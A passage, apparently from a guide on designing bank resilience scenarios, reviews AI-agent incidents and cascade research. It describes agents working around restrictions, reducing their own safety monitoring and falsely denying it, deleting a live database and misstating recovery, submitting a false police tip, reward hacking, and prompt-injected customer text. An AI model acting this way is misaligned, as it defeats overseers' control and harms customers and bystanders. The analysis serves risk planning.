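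Anthropic's best-known example is a false tip that one of its models sent to the police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form there indicating that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found the entry marked as spam in the site's records, and that it had never gone to investigators.

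The model had the same access as any visitor, since a public form accepts whatever someone types into it. Nobody had told the model to stay off sites where a false entry could do harm. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* dates that contact to 7 October, 81 days after the event. A bank's agent can reach similar forms, including fraud reports about other banks' customers and reports of suspicious activity to the authorities. A false entry in one of those could get an innocent person's account frozen.

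Better instructions help up to a point. According to Park, Anthropic thinks it could have avoided some of its failures by specifying the target, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. But it accepts that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it also uses training and automatic filters. A bank can write careful instructions for a planned process, but it has less control over what staff type day to day.

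Ambiguous instructions can also lead an agent to weaken the controls on itself. ABC News reported in October that OpenAI had described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to reduce the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said that the behaviour might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation. For a scenario writer, the cause matters less than the result, which was that the firm had less monitoring than it believed and received a false report from the agent. An exercise could give participants an incomplete activity log and a reassuring summary written by the agent, and test whether anyone checks the summary against the payment records.

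### Carrying on after a block

Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its October report "persistence", meaning that Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping". Persistence can lead to unauthorised access if the agent enters a system closed to it, or to goal overreach if it uses permissions it already has.

Training partly explains this behaviour. Developers teach models many skills through reinforcement learning, in which software rewards attempts that succeed at a task. If a training exercise contains a loophole, a model can earn rewards by exploiting it, which researchers call reward hacking. The model then learns that getting around restrictions works, and may do the same elsewhere. A bank cannot inspect the training of a model it rents, so it has to assume that an agent blocked by one of its systems may look for another route.

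In the mildest of Anthropic's categories, several models got round a limit on the length of web addresses that Claude's page-fetching tool would accept. They used free services that turn a long address into a short one. Anthropic found the behaviour itself, and the operator of one such service, da.gd, also got in touch. The harm was slight, but the models had bypassed a limit that engineers had set on purpose. The held-payments agent could similarly get round the £5,000 limit in its instructions by releasing a £9,000 payment in two parts, each below the limit.

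In one case outside a test, an agent's persistence harmed another customer. Jungco (2026) reports in *Claude-Powered Agent Exploits Australian Gym API* that an agent using a gym's booking system exploited a flaw in it and removed another member from a waiting list. The task was trivial, and the other member had no connection to the agent or its user. Bank customers may soon have agents that look for ways around a bank's limits, although those agents would come from outside the bank.

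In a bank, the scenario could begin when the held-payments agent empties its queue by switching off name matching, a rule that was working as intended. The dashboards then show an improvement because fewer payments are waiting. Staff may notice the problem only when complaints about misdirected payments rise, or when someone asks why the queue has been empty for two days.

### Destructive shortcuts

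An agent that exceeds its task can destroy what it was supposed to look after. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had ordered a freeze on changes, but the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent had direct access to that database because Replit did not keep test and live databases separate at the time.

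Lemkin discovered the loss quickly because his application's data was gone. The agent then made recovery harder by reporting that he could not restore the data by rolling back the database. When he tried the rollback, it worked. The agent also wrote that it had panicked. A model generates such explanations afterwards, so an investigator should not treat them as a record of what caused the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test and live databases automatically.

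According to the Financial Times, the Kiro outage followed a similar course, with deletion being a quick way to get a working system. A payments agent could similarly cancel every held payment and return the money, which would empty the queue but leave rents and wages unpaid. An agent assigned to remove duplicate payees could delete the whole list and rebuild it from an incomplete copy. In both cases, the agent would record the task as finished.

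Destructive actions are easier to detect than misplaced releases, but recovery depends on what the agent had access to. If its credentials also cover the backups, the bank may have nothing to restore from. Restoring the payee list would not send the cancelled payments, and staff would have to work out which ones customers still wanted.

### How often agents overreach

Public incidents show that these failures happen, but not how often. Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic's October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Controlled tests fill some of this gap, although their results depend heavily on how the tests are designed.

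Aikido Security's rerun of the gym case is the test closest to a bank's situation. According to ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026), the researchers built an imitation booking site that let members book up to seven days ahead. Only the web page enforced this limit. The server would accept any date and would cancel a booking without checking whose it was. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with its safety training in place and extended reasoning turned off.

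The agent got round the seven-day limit in nine of ten runs. In two of the ten it went on to cancel another member's confirmed booking, and in one of those its output expressed regret for it. The design matches a common weakness in banks, where a screen hides an option that the system behind it still accepts. The £5,000 limit is weaker still, because not even a screen enforces it. Ten runs are too few to estimate rates precisely. Two cancellations in ten runs are consistent with a true rate between about 6% and 51%, at the 95% confidence level.

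The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, produced a larger sample. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The same calculation gives a range of about 11% to 35%. Since the task was to hack something, the result is mainly evidence of how well a model stays within the limits of an aggressive assignment. A bank that uses agents to test its own defences should take the result seriously, but the rate would be a poor estimate for an agent that checks payees.

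Monitoring has produced much lower figures. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial digest of the system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Mythos Preview, states that Anthropic's monitors found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs of the model). The digest also describes a coding test in which Mythos Preview behaved destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for the older Opus 4.6. The researchers supplied the opening of the model's output in that test, so the results are better evidence of whether a model continues bad behaviour than of how often it starts it.

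These figures differ by a factor of thousands, partly because they count different things. A rate per completion can be much smaller than a rate per task because one task may take many completions. The held-payments agent uses seven completions in a simple case, six for tool calls and one for the final output. If the bank handles 2,000 held payments a day, the agent produces 14,000 completions, and a rate of 0.01% would mean between one and two circumventions a day. The monitors' figure is a ceiling for one model in other work, and a model that is often blocked would probably have a higher rate. To get a usable figure, a bank needs to test its own agent, with its own tools, on cases where something blocks the agent.

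### What the incidents give a scenario writer

| Incident and setting | Trigger | Available permission | Wrong action | Detection delay | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June 2026; internal OpenAI run | Another source refused the data | A public page with a flaw | Read non-public files | Up to 54 days for OpenAI; 84 for the agency | No sign of access to patient records |
| Hugging Face, July 2026; test | A hard hacking exercise | Flaws in the test environment; exposed credentials | Broke into live systems | A few days for Hugging Face; about a week for OpenAI | Intrusion at one company; accounts on four other services |
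| Claude Opus 4.6 hacking exercise, January 2026; test | A hacking task | An accidental internet connection | Entered an outside organisation's system | About seven months | Unauthorised access to a real organisation |
| Philadelphia police tip, July 2026; test | An open-ended instruction | A public form | Submitted false information | 81 days for the police | None beyond a spam entry |
| University server, 2026; test | A tool returned an error | A public website with a flaw | Ran a calculation on the server | Unclear | Minimal, according to Anthropic |
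| Georgia vote counts, 2026; internal use | The data carried a fee | A token from an old web page | Took the data without paying | Unclear | An unpaid fee |
| Gym booking, 2026; ordinary use | A booking the agent could not simply make | A booking system with a flaw | Removed another member from a waiting list | Unclear | A lost place |
| Replit, July 2025; ordinary use | Coding work during a freeze | Direct access to the live database | Deleted the database | Short, as the data had gone | Lost records, later restored |
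| Kiro at AWS, December 2025; ordinary use; cause disputed | A change to a live system | A role with excess permissions | Deleted and recreated the environment | Probably short, as a service stopped | A 13-hour outage |

The figure for OpenAI's delay in the Hugging Face case comes from unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Across the table, people noticed quickly when data or a service disappeared, but several of the less noticeable failures took months to come to light. A scenario in which staff spot an unauthorised query within an hour would therefore be generous to the bank.

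Finding past incidents in old records is also hard. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of its hacking exercises and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, and an initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. A bank may have far fewer records, but it may also delete them sooner. If it keeps detailed agent logs for 30 days and discovers the failure after 80, investigators will have to reconstruct events from payment records and customer complaints.

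The delays were long because many of these runs were tests and nobody was reading the transcripts as they happened, which may not be the case at a bank. The developers have since added live controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A bank with a similar control could justify a shorter delay in its scenario if it has checked that the control detects misuse of valid credentials as well as attempts to break out.

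The premises below apply these patterns to the bank's payments service. The figures in them are illustrative.

| Failure | Scenario premise |
|---|---|
| Over-broad credentials | For five weeks the held-payments agent has been copying other customers' transactions into its case notes, using access it inherited from the team it replaced. An access review finds this on a Friday afternoon, when staff have already sent some of the notes to other banks. |
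| Hostile text | A customer's reply contains hidden instructions, and the agent marks a fraudster's account as verified and releases £4,800 to it. The same text is waiting in 60 open cases, and the agent is still working through the queue. |
| Workaround by the agent itself | The payee-checking service fails, and the agent uses an engineer's password from an old script to query the payee database directly. Eleven weeks later the model's supplier reports this in an email to the bank's general security mailbox, after the bank has deleted the detailed logs. |
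| Ambiguous instructions | A manager tells the agent to clear the queue by 5 p.m. and does not mention doubtful cases. By the next morning it has released 1,300 payments that staff should have reviewed, and the first complaints are arriving. |
| Persistence after a block | The screening software keeps stopping a batch of mismatched payments, so the agent switches off the name-matching rule with its own credentials. Payments move faster than usual for two days, and every monitoring screen stays green. |
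| Destructive shortcut | An agent with the task of removing duplicate payees deletes the full list and rebuilds it from an incomplete copy. Its closing message states that the bank cannot restore the original, and thousands of standing orders are due at midnight. |

None of the premises explains why the model took the action. Investigators may not know why during the incident, and OpenAI could not fully explain its own monitoring cases afterwards. Before anyone can tell them the cause, participants should have to decide whether to stop the agent, which credentials to revoke and which past actions to review.

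## How one agent's error spreads through tools, other agents and shared models

An agent's error can do far more damage once other systems act on it. This can happen in three ways: the agent's output can become the next tool's input, another agent can accept its message as a fact or an instruction, or a change to one shared model can make many agents go wrong at the same time. These routes differ in how fast they spread an error and where a bank can stop it.

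### From one tool to the next

Suppose the held-payments agent checks a payee and gets a partial match because the customer typed "J Marsh" and the account belongs to "J Marsh Trading". The model treats this as a full match, and the agent marks the account as verified. The message to the customer, the release of the payment and the closing note then all depend on the same mistake.

The screening software then reads the mark, a yes-or-no field that can't record the doubt in the original result. The next customer's payment to the account goes through without a hold, and an overnight job copies the account to the fraud team's list of trusted payees.

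Every tool in this chain works as designed. The release tool checks that the account exists and that the customer has enough money, and both are true. More checks of this kind would not help, because none of them would re-examine the partial match.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In a well-documented case from 2012, before AI agents existed, an automated system at Knight Capital acted faster than people could respond. Knight was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, used a counter to stop once an order was complete. The timeline below comes from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that settled the case.

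| Date or time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves it on the servers |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter elsewhere in the code and does not retest Power Peg |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code in stages, and a technician misses one of eight servers |
| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sends staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, and nobody acts on them |
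| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without stopping |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff look for the fault while the router keeps trading |

The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so customers' orders activated the old function on the server the technician had missed. The router turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and $3.15 billion of short positions (sales of shares it did not own). It lost more than $460 million.

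Another part of Knight's system had recorded the customers' orders as complete, but this information never reached the router. The unexplained trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit that no automatic control enforced. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

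In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The error also harmed other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under its market access rule.

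Knight's router repeated one kind of action, so a filter for duplicate orders could have caught it. But an agent working from a false premise can take many different actions, such as marking a payee, reassuring a customer and changing a rule, and each may look normal on its own. If staff block one tool, the agent may also look for another way to act, as some of Anthropic's models did.

Speed would probably matter less for an AI agent than it did at Knight Capital. A model usually needs seconds for each step, so one agent could not make 1,500 trades a second, although a bank can run many copies at once. A payments agent's error is more likely to build up over days because nobody recognises it. Knight is good evidence of what happens when a firm has no automatic limit and no plan for stopping a system, but not of how often models go wrong.

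### From one agent to another

Banks may divide a task among several agents. For example, one agent investigates the payee, a second decides whether to release the payment and a third writes to the customer. The software copies the first agent's conclusion into the second agent's input, often without the evidence behind it.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an error cascades when agents use one another's output as premises, repetition reinforces a claim, and systems store unverified claims for later use. Agents may also treat agreement among themselves as evidence that a claim is correct, according to *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026). If three agents have read the same case note and all call a payee genuine, a reviewer might count three confirmations when there is only one source.

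In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked how a single false claim spread through groups of agents. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its conclusion depended on it, even if the agent never repeated it. By the end, 82% to 100% of agents had adopted the claim, depending on how the group was connected. In groups with a central coordinator, every agent adopted it. Because agents can rely on a claim without repeating it, a bank that searched its logs for the original wording would miss some of the affected decisions.

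An error may persist after the agent that introduced it is removed. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, gave groups of five agents 120 puzzles about where an object had ended up. Each agent had seen only some of the object's moves, so they had to share what they knew. When all five were honest, most of the group found the right answer in 72.5% of runs. When one agent with key evidence lied, the rate fell to 14.17%. The honest agents kept passing on the false account after the liar had left. Observers with no evidence of their own made false agreement less common but did not help the group find the truth.

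That agent deliberately deceived the others and kept defending its story, so the fall is probably larger than an honest mistake would cause. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that errors usually shrank in short chains of agents. They ran 500 chains in which agents successively revised answers on subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Across the two handovers, 21.3% of tracked claims were errors that persisted and 7.3% were errors that got worse, and both shares were smaller at the second handover. But factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because later agents deleted or wrongly corrected true statements.

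The two results are compatible if agents correct what they can check. A model has probably learned a lot about DNA in training and can fix another agent's mistake about it, but training doesn't teach it who owns a particular bank account, so it has to rely on the earlier agent or query the record again. Payments work is closer to Yan's puzzles in this respect, so scenario designers should not assume that a second agent will catch the first one's error.

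A message can also spread harm by acting as an instruction. The investigating agent might write "duty manager has approved, release now", leading the second agent to release the payment with its own valid credentials. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, treat such persuasion as a separate channel of contagion that ordinary network security does not address. They suggest showing agents where each message came from and ensuring that one agent's request never carries a manager's authority.

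### One model behind many agents

In the third route, agents that share a model can fail together without exchanging messages. Suppose a supplier updates its model on Sunday night, and the new version is better at most tasks but interprets "doubtful" more narrowly. On Monday, agents at every bank that uses the model release payments they would have passed to staff on Friday. Each bank sees only its own wrong payments and may spend the morning looking for a fault in its own systems.

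*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of a shared error and a local one. The researchers built groups of agents on three of Alibaba's Qwen models, connected them in six ways, and asked them questions that required facts from several documents. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when the researchers gave the same factual error to every agent reading the shared input, and by about 2 to 4 points when they gave it to only one agent. The error was in the documents, so the experiment is an analogy for a faulty model update rather than a test of one.

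Nagaraj and Lee, US Federal Reserve staff writing in a personal capacity, explain mathematically why adding agents does not reduce the harm per agent from a shared fault. They divide each agent's harm into a part from its own errors and a part that affects all agents at once. In a large fleet, the separate errors average out, but the shared part stays the same size per agent.

In the paper's numerical example, a shared fault occurs in 3% of periods and adds one unit of harm per agent. Separate errors add an average of 0.15 units per agent, so average harm is 0.18. In a very large fleet, the shared fault is present in three-fifths of the worst 5% of periods, so average harm per agent in those periods is 0.6 plus 0.15, or 0.75. A simulation with 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shared fault, average harm in the worst 5% of periods would approach 0.15 as the fleet grew.

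This limits what a bank gains by using one agent to check another. A second copy of the same model can catch an occasional slip, but both copies may misread "doubtful" in the same way. Using a different model would reduce this risk but might not remove it. Nagaraj and Lee show that even agents on unrelated models could fail together if they all relied more on one another under stress, though they call that increased reliance a conjecture. They also cite a herding experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025), in which models given no special instructions followed their own information more often than finance professionals had.

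### When an error dies out and when it grows

Whether an error keeps spreading between agents depends on the branching ratio, the average number of further agents that each failing agent causes to fail. The error tends to die out if the ratio is below one, but can reach a large part of the fleet if it is above one. In the simplest case, the ratio is the number of agents that receive each agent's work multiplied by the chance that each recipient accepts an error.

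| Agents receiving the work | Chance that each accepts the error | Branching ratio | Likely extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 0.4 | Fewer than 2 agents on average, including the first |
| 4 | 20% | 0.8 | 5 agents on average, including the first |
| 4 | 40% | 1.6 | About 64% of a large fleet, if the error takes hold |

In the second row, one failure leads on average to 0.8 more, then 0.64, then 0.51, for a total of five including the first. In the third row, the numbers rise from 1 to 1.6 to 2.56, and so on until there are no new agents for the error to reach. A modest change in how readily agents accept a claim can therefore turn a handful of bad cases into a failure of the whole service.

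The experiments suggest that a ratio above one is possible, meaning that each error spreads to more than one other agent on average. Xie and colleagues estimated a 37% chance per round that an error would pass between two connected agents in decentralised groups. In the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, errors shrank on average, but errors that persisted or got worse made up about 29% of claim transitions. If four agents read each result and accept errors at roughly 29%, the ratio is slightly above one. Neither experiment involved a bank, so these are rough indications.

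Messages between agents can push an apparently safe system over the threshold. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, technical links such as shared tools give a ratio of 0.8, and persuasion adds 0.4, for a total of 1.2. An outbreak can then reach 31% of the fleet. This assumes that a persuaded agent can spread the failure through both channels. If it can only pass on the message, the outbreak dies out.

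Dividing the fleet into isolated groups limits the damage from a single failing agent. If each failing agent initially causes two others to fail on average, the outbreak reaches about 80% of an undivided fleet but only 20% if the bank splits the fleet into four groups. But isolation does little against a bad model update, because the update reaches all four groups at once.

Nagaraj and Lee say that all their parameters are illustrative and that the problem of estimating real ones is still unsolved. Their formulas also describe large, randomly connected fleets, whereas a bank might have a dozen agents in a fixed arrangement. A scenario writer can use the ratio to decide which links to examine, but should not present 64% or 31% as a forecast.

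### A simulated failure at an AI vendor

Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, simulates how trouble at an AI vendor could spread through a banking system. Leytes works at NICE Actimize, which sells software for detecting financial crime. The vendors and banks in the model are invented. It has 60 vendors and 220 banks, with 2,476 links between vendors and banks and 1,400 loans or other exposures between banks.

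Each run starts with an attacker compromising a vendor. At every step, the problem may spread to other vendors that serve the same banks, and affected vendors may recover. Banks that rely on an affected vendor gradually become impaired. Once a bank is impaired enough, it passes losses to the banks it owes money to, and some of those may default. Leytes ran six scenarios 20 times each. The figures in brackets are the 95th percentile, the level we would expect only one run in 20 to exceed.

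| Scenario | Impaired banks, of 220 | Loss, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| One highly critical vendor | 128 (156) | 1,612 (3,104) |
| One vendor of medium criticality | 71 (99) | 194 (612) |
| One vendor of low criticality | 12 (28) | 0 (0) |
| Two highly critical vendors together | 187 (211) | 3,021 (5,890) |
| One highly critical vendor, with repairs taking twice as long | 152 (188) | 2,342 (4,774) |
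| One highly critical vendor, with more links between banks | 141 (177) | 2,113 (4,418) |

A vendor's importance matters more than the number of vendors affected. When Leytes compromised ten minor vendors at once, only about 27 banks became impaired and losses were close to zero. A scenario can also use the timing from a worked case, in which banks' results worsen for three days before any bank records a loss. The number of impaired banks peaks on day 12, a week after the number of affected vendors peaks.

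The dollar figures are much less useful because they come from synthetic data. Leytes states that the data do not represent any real country or vendor and that no result is a forecast. The figures can show what follows from the assumptions, but not whether real banks are connected as assumed or how quickly their staff would respond.

The simulation assumes that a problem can spread between vendors simply because they share a bank as a customer, and each affected vendor would at first infect about 23 others. This assumption fits a misbehaving agent particularly badly, because a model that misreads "doubtful" would not make another company's model do the same. An intruder might move between companies, though Leytes acknowledges that this would depend on shared code and login systems. A firm adapting these scenarios should remove the spread between vendors, which would probably reduce the losses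 considerably.

### What a cascade scenario must specify

A cascade scenario needs to list each link the error passes through, the delay there and the places where the bank can cut the chain. The example below follows the Sunday-night update through one bank, with illustrative timings.

| Link | Delay | Where the bank can cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's update to the bank's agent | None from Monday's first case | Keep the old version until the bank has tested the new one |
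| Agent to payee record | Seconds | Require a second source for every "verified" mark |
| Payee record to screening software | Until the next payment to that account | Ignore all marks the agent has made since the update |
| Payee record to customer-service agent | Hours, until a customer asks | Show that agent who made the mark and on what evidence |
| Payment release to receiving bank | Seconds | Hold the agent's releases for an hour |
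| Payee record to other banks that use it | Overnight | Stop the nightly transfer |

The delays determine how far the error travels before staff can act. Suppose the branching ratio is 1.6 and each handover between agents takes 30 minutes. If staff stop the chain after one hour, about five agents will have failed on average. If they stop it after three hours, about 43 will have failed. With a ratio of 0.8, only about four would have failed after three hours. Exercise participants should therefore receive information at realistic times, because revealing the whole chain at the start removes most of the difficulty.

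Each possible cut also needs an owner and an estimate of the disruption it would cause. Holding every release for an hour delays genuine payments, and someone must have the authority to accept that. But the hold can make a large difference because it gives reviewers a chance to stop an irreversible action. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring cannot reduce the shared risk of irreversible harm, but they assume that reviewers cannot stop such an action in time.

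Staff may also disable the wrong part of the chain, as Knight did when it removed the working code. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent in a group and tried to identify it from the results. Choosing the agent whose behaviour had changed most was right 43% of the time. A method that allowed for errors inherited from earlier agents was right 77% of the time, but it needed measurements of how each agent normally responds. A bank without these measurements should expect some wrong guesses. Even after a correct guess, other agents will keep using the false marks and case notes until staff remove them.

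The scenario should name the firms that share the model, as far as the bank knows them, and the version each one runs. It should also state whether the bank's backup agent uses the same model and whether the supplier can restore the old version for one customer at a time. If several banks share the fault, they may slow one another's recovery, because all of them will be calling the same supplier on Monday morning and the receiving banks they ask to return money may be dealing with wrong payments of their own.

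## Choosing scenarios that are plausible

A chain of failures like the one that followed the Sunday-night update is useful for testing only if managers believe it could happen at their bank. EU and UK rules require severe but plausible scenarios and leave each firm to judge what is plausible. A firm assessing a power cut can start with how often power cuts happen. It has no comparable record for AI agents, so it needs another way to decide which scenarios are worth testing.

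### Why past frequencies do not settle it

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt the bank would then lose, and the amount outstanding. Nagaraj and Lee adapt this formula to a single agent by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and the agent's blast radius. A bank can estimate the blast radius from the agent's credentials. The probability is much harder to estimate, because most banks have only recently started using agents, whereas lenders have decades of data on defaults.

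Even a clean record only rules out failures above a certain rate. If a failure happens three times on average in a given period, there is about a 5% chance of seeing none. Suppose the held-payments agent has handled 2,000 cases a day for 180 days with no known failure. At the 95% confidence level, this only rules out failure rates above one every 60 days. If the supplier replaced the model 30 days ago, the new model's record only rules out rates above one every ten days. Both figures assume that failures are independent and that staff would have noticed one, although several of the public incidents went unnoticed for months.

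The frequency of severe failures is even harder to estimate. To show with the same confidence that a failure happens less than once in ten years, a bank would need 30 years without one. No agent will stay the same for that long. AskFuzz's *FCA AI roadmap outlines future of digital money* reports that the FCA has counted more than 20 new frontier models, the most capable kind, since late 2025. A new model may respond differently to the same instructions. An agent's permissions also change, and a new tool can let it cause harm that was impossible while the bank was building its record.

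Public incidents are also a poor basis for estimating how often agents misbehave, because the reports depend on who looks and who publishes. OpenAI and Anthropic have searched huge numbers of transcripts and described some of what they found. A bank that catches its agent using someone else's password may fix the problem without telling the public.

Frequencies still help when they come from the agent in question. If a bank's agent exceeded its limits twice last month, the bank needs little further evidence that the agent could do so again. An elicitation test can also produce a rate for the current version, but the bank would need to repeat it whenever the model, instructions or tools change.

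### Four checks

The checks below are an original synthesis of the rules, incidents and experiments, and no regulator has endorsed them. Staff can mostly complete them from records and system settings, without estimating probabilities.

- Has something like it happened?
- Does the firm have an agent with that authority, or will it soon have one?
- Is every step possible with permissions that exist today?
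- How many independent failures must coincide?

A precedent should match the scenario in what triggered the agent, what access it had and what it did. The Kiro outage is a fair precedent for a payments agent that deletes a payee list, even though Amazon Web Services is not a bank. The false police tip would be a poor precedent for an agent that steals money. Near misses inside the firm also count, such as when the payment system blocks an agent's attempt to release a payment above the limit. A lack of precedent alone should not rule out a scenario, because the record of incidents is so short.

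To find agents with the relevant authority, staff need to search suppliers' products and lists of system accounts as well as the firm's AI register. They should judge each agent's authority by what its credentials allow, since the scenario concerns an agent that does more than the firm intended. "Soon" can reasonably mean within a year, because DORA requires firms to test their continuity plans at least yearly.

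To check permissions, staff go through the scenario one tool call at a time. For each call, they identify the credential it uses, the system that accepts it and any limit that system enforces, then try the call in a test copy of the system. A limit that exists only in the agent's instructions does not block the step, and neither does hiding a button on the screen. For an agent the firm has not yet introduced, staff can use the permissions in the approved design. If a step needs an undiscovered software flaw, the flaw counts as one of the failures that must coincide.

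How often a wrong action gets past several controls depends heavily on whether the controls fail independently. Suppose an agent attempts 20 wrong actions a day, and three controls each miss one in 100. If the controls fail independently, one wrong action gets past all three about every 137 years. If two of the controls are copies of the same model and always miss the same cases, a wrong action gets through about every 500 days.

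A weakness that is already present, such as a role with too many permissions, does not add to the count of failures because nothing further has to go wrong. Linked failures count once. For example, an agent that fails to get past one control may look for a way around the next, so the two attempts are linked. A bank can reasonably start by accepting scenarios that need one or two independent failures and requiring a specific reason to accept any that need more. This cut-off is a judgement, and a bank whose failure could harm the wider financial system might set it higher.

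### One scenario that passes and one that fails

In one scenario, the held-payments agent switches off the name-matching rule and nobody notices for two days. In another, the same agent sends £2 billion of the bank's own money abroad on a Friday evening and deletes the backups to hide it. We assume that this bank runs its high-value payments on a separate network, keeps the signing key in a secure device, requires two people to approve each transfer and stores its backups offline.

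| Check | Switching off name matching | Sending £2 billion abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Agents have weakened their own monitoring and worked around restrictions | Agents have broken into live systems, but the public cases do not include a theft like this |
| Agent with that authority | Already working on held payments | None, and none planned |
| Steps possible today | Yes, because its role can edit the rule without a second approval | No, because its credentials do not work on the high-value network |
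| Independent failures | One, the agent's own action | At least four: the network barrier, the signing device, the two approvals and the offline backups |

The name-matching scenario passes easily. The two-day delay does not count as another failure, because the agent's action also shortens the queue and makes the dashboards look better. The missing second approval is an existing weakness that the bank could fix before running any exercise. It would then have to rewrite the scenario, perhaps so that the agent asks for the rule change and a busy manager approves it.

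The £2 billion scenario fails the checks, although it is not strictly impossible. OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face by combining several weaknesses, so a row of barriers can be weaker than it looks. But managers would spend the exercise arguing about how the agent got in, so the bank would learn little. A smaller version might pass. If an agent prepares the file of high-value payments and both approvers rely on its summary, an error in the summary can get past both of them. The bank should repeat the checks if it plans to connect an agent to the high-value network.

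### What UK firms let agents do

The best public evidence on which agents UK firms have is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the FCA published on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers responded, and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included the detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within 12 months.

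The survey distinguished four levels of authority. A firm could report more than one, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The last column applies each level to the held-payments agent.

| What the agents may do | Share of firms | Approximate number of firms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% | 84 | Recommends releasing a payment, and staff decide |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% | 48 | Releases payments of up to £5,000 when the checks find no problems |
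| Act with human approval for certain actions | 22% | 23 | Releases small payments and asks staff to approve larger ones |
| Start and carry out actions with limited live human involvement | 2% | 2 | Decides which payments to investigate and acts on its findings |

Firms most often used agents for coding and general office productivity. Only 16% used them for automated messages to customers, although planned deployments would raise this to 34%. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within the next year, for sensitive activities such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. A scenario about a payments agent is therefore plausible today for perhaps nine of the 105 firms. Some others may have agents that affect payments without initiating them, for example by releasing a payment that a customer has already made.

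The survey also suggests that written AI policies are more common than day-to-day controls. DIGIT reports that 94% of these firms had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic system reviews. A firm whose policy requires staff to supervise an agent may therefore have nobody watching when the agent changes a rule.

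Suppliers provided 39% of reported AI systems, and 53% of those that firms classified as highly material, up from 35% in 2024. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), drawing on a Financial Times report about the survey, adds that only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of these third-party systems, while 81% relied mainly on suppliers' own safety assurances. A firm in that position might deploy a supplier's update without finding out how it changes the agent's behaviour. Before writing a scenario, the firm should check whether updates take effect automatically and whether staff have written instructions for stopping the agent.

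These figures are self-reported, and the firms that finished the longer questionnaire may be more interested in AI than those that did not. The sample had 105 firms, so the 2% figure represents about two of them and could easily have been 1% or 4%. The regulators described the results as evidence about the participating firms and warned against direct comparison with earlier surveys, because the respondents and scope had changed.

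### Whether low autonomy makes agent scenarios premature

A resilience manager could look at these results and decide not to rehearse the failure of an AI agent until the firm has one. Almost no firm allows agents broad autonomy, and 凤凰网 reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that four of the five most common uses of AI in the industry were back-office functions. Testing also takes senior staff time that could go to supplier outages and cyber-attacks, which are already happening.

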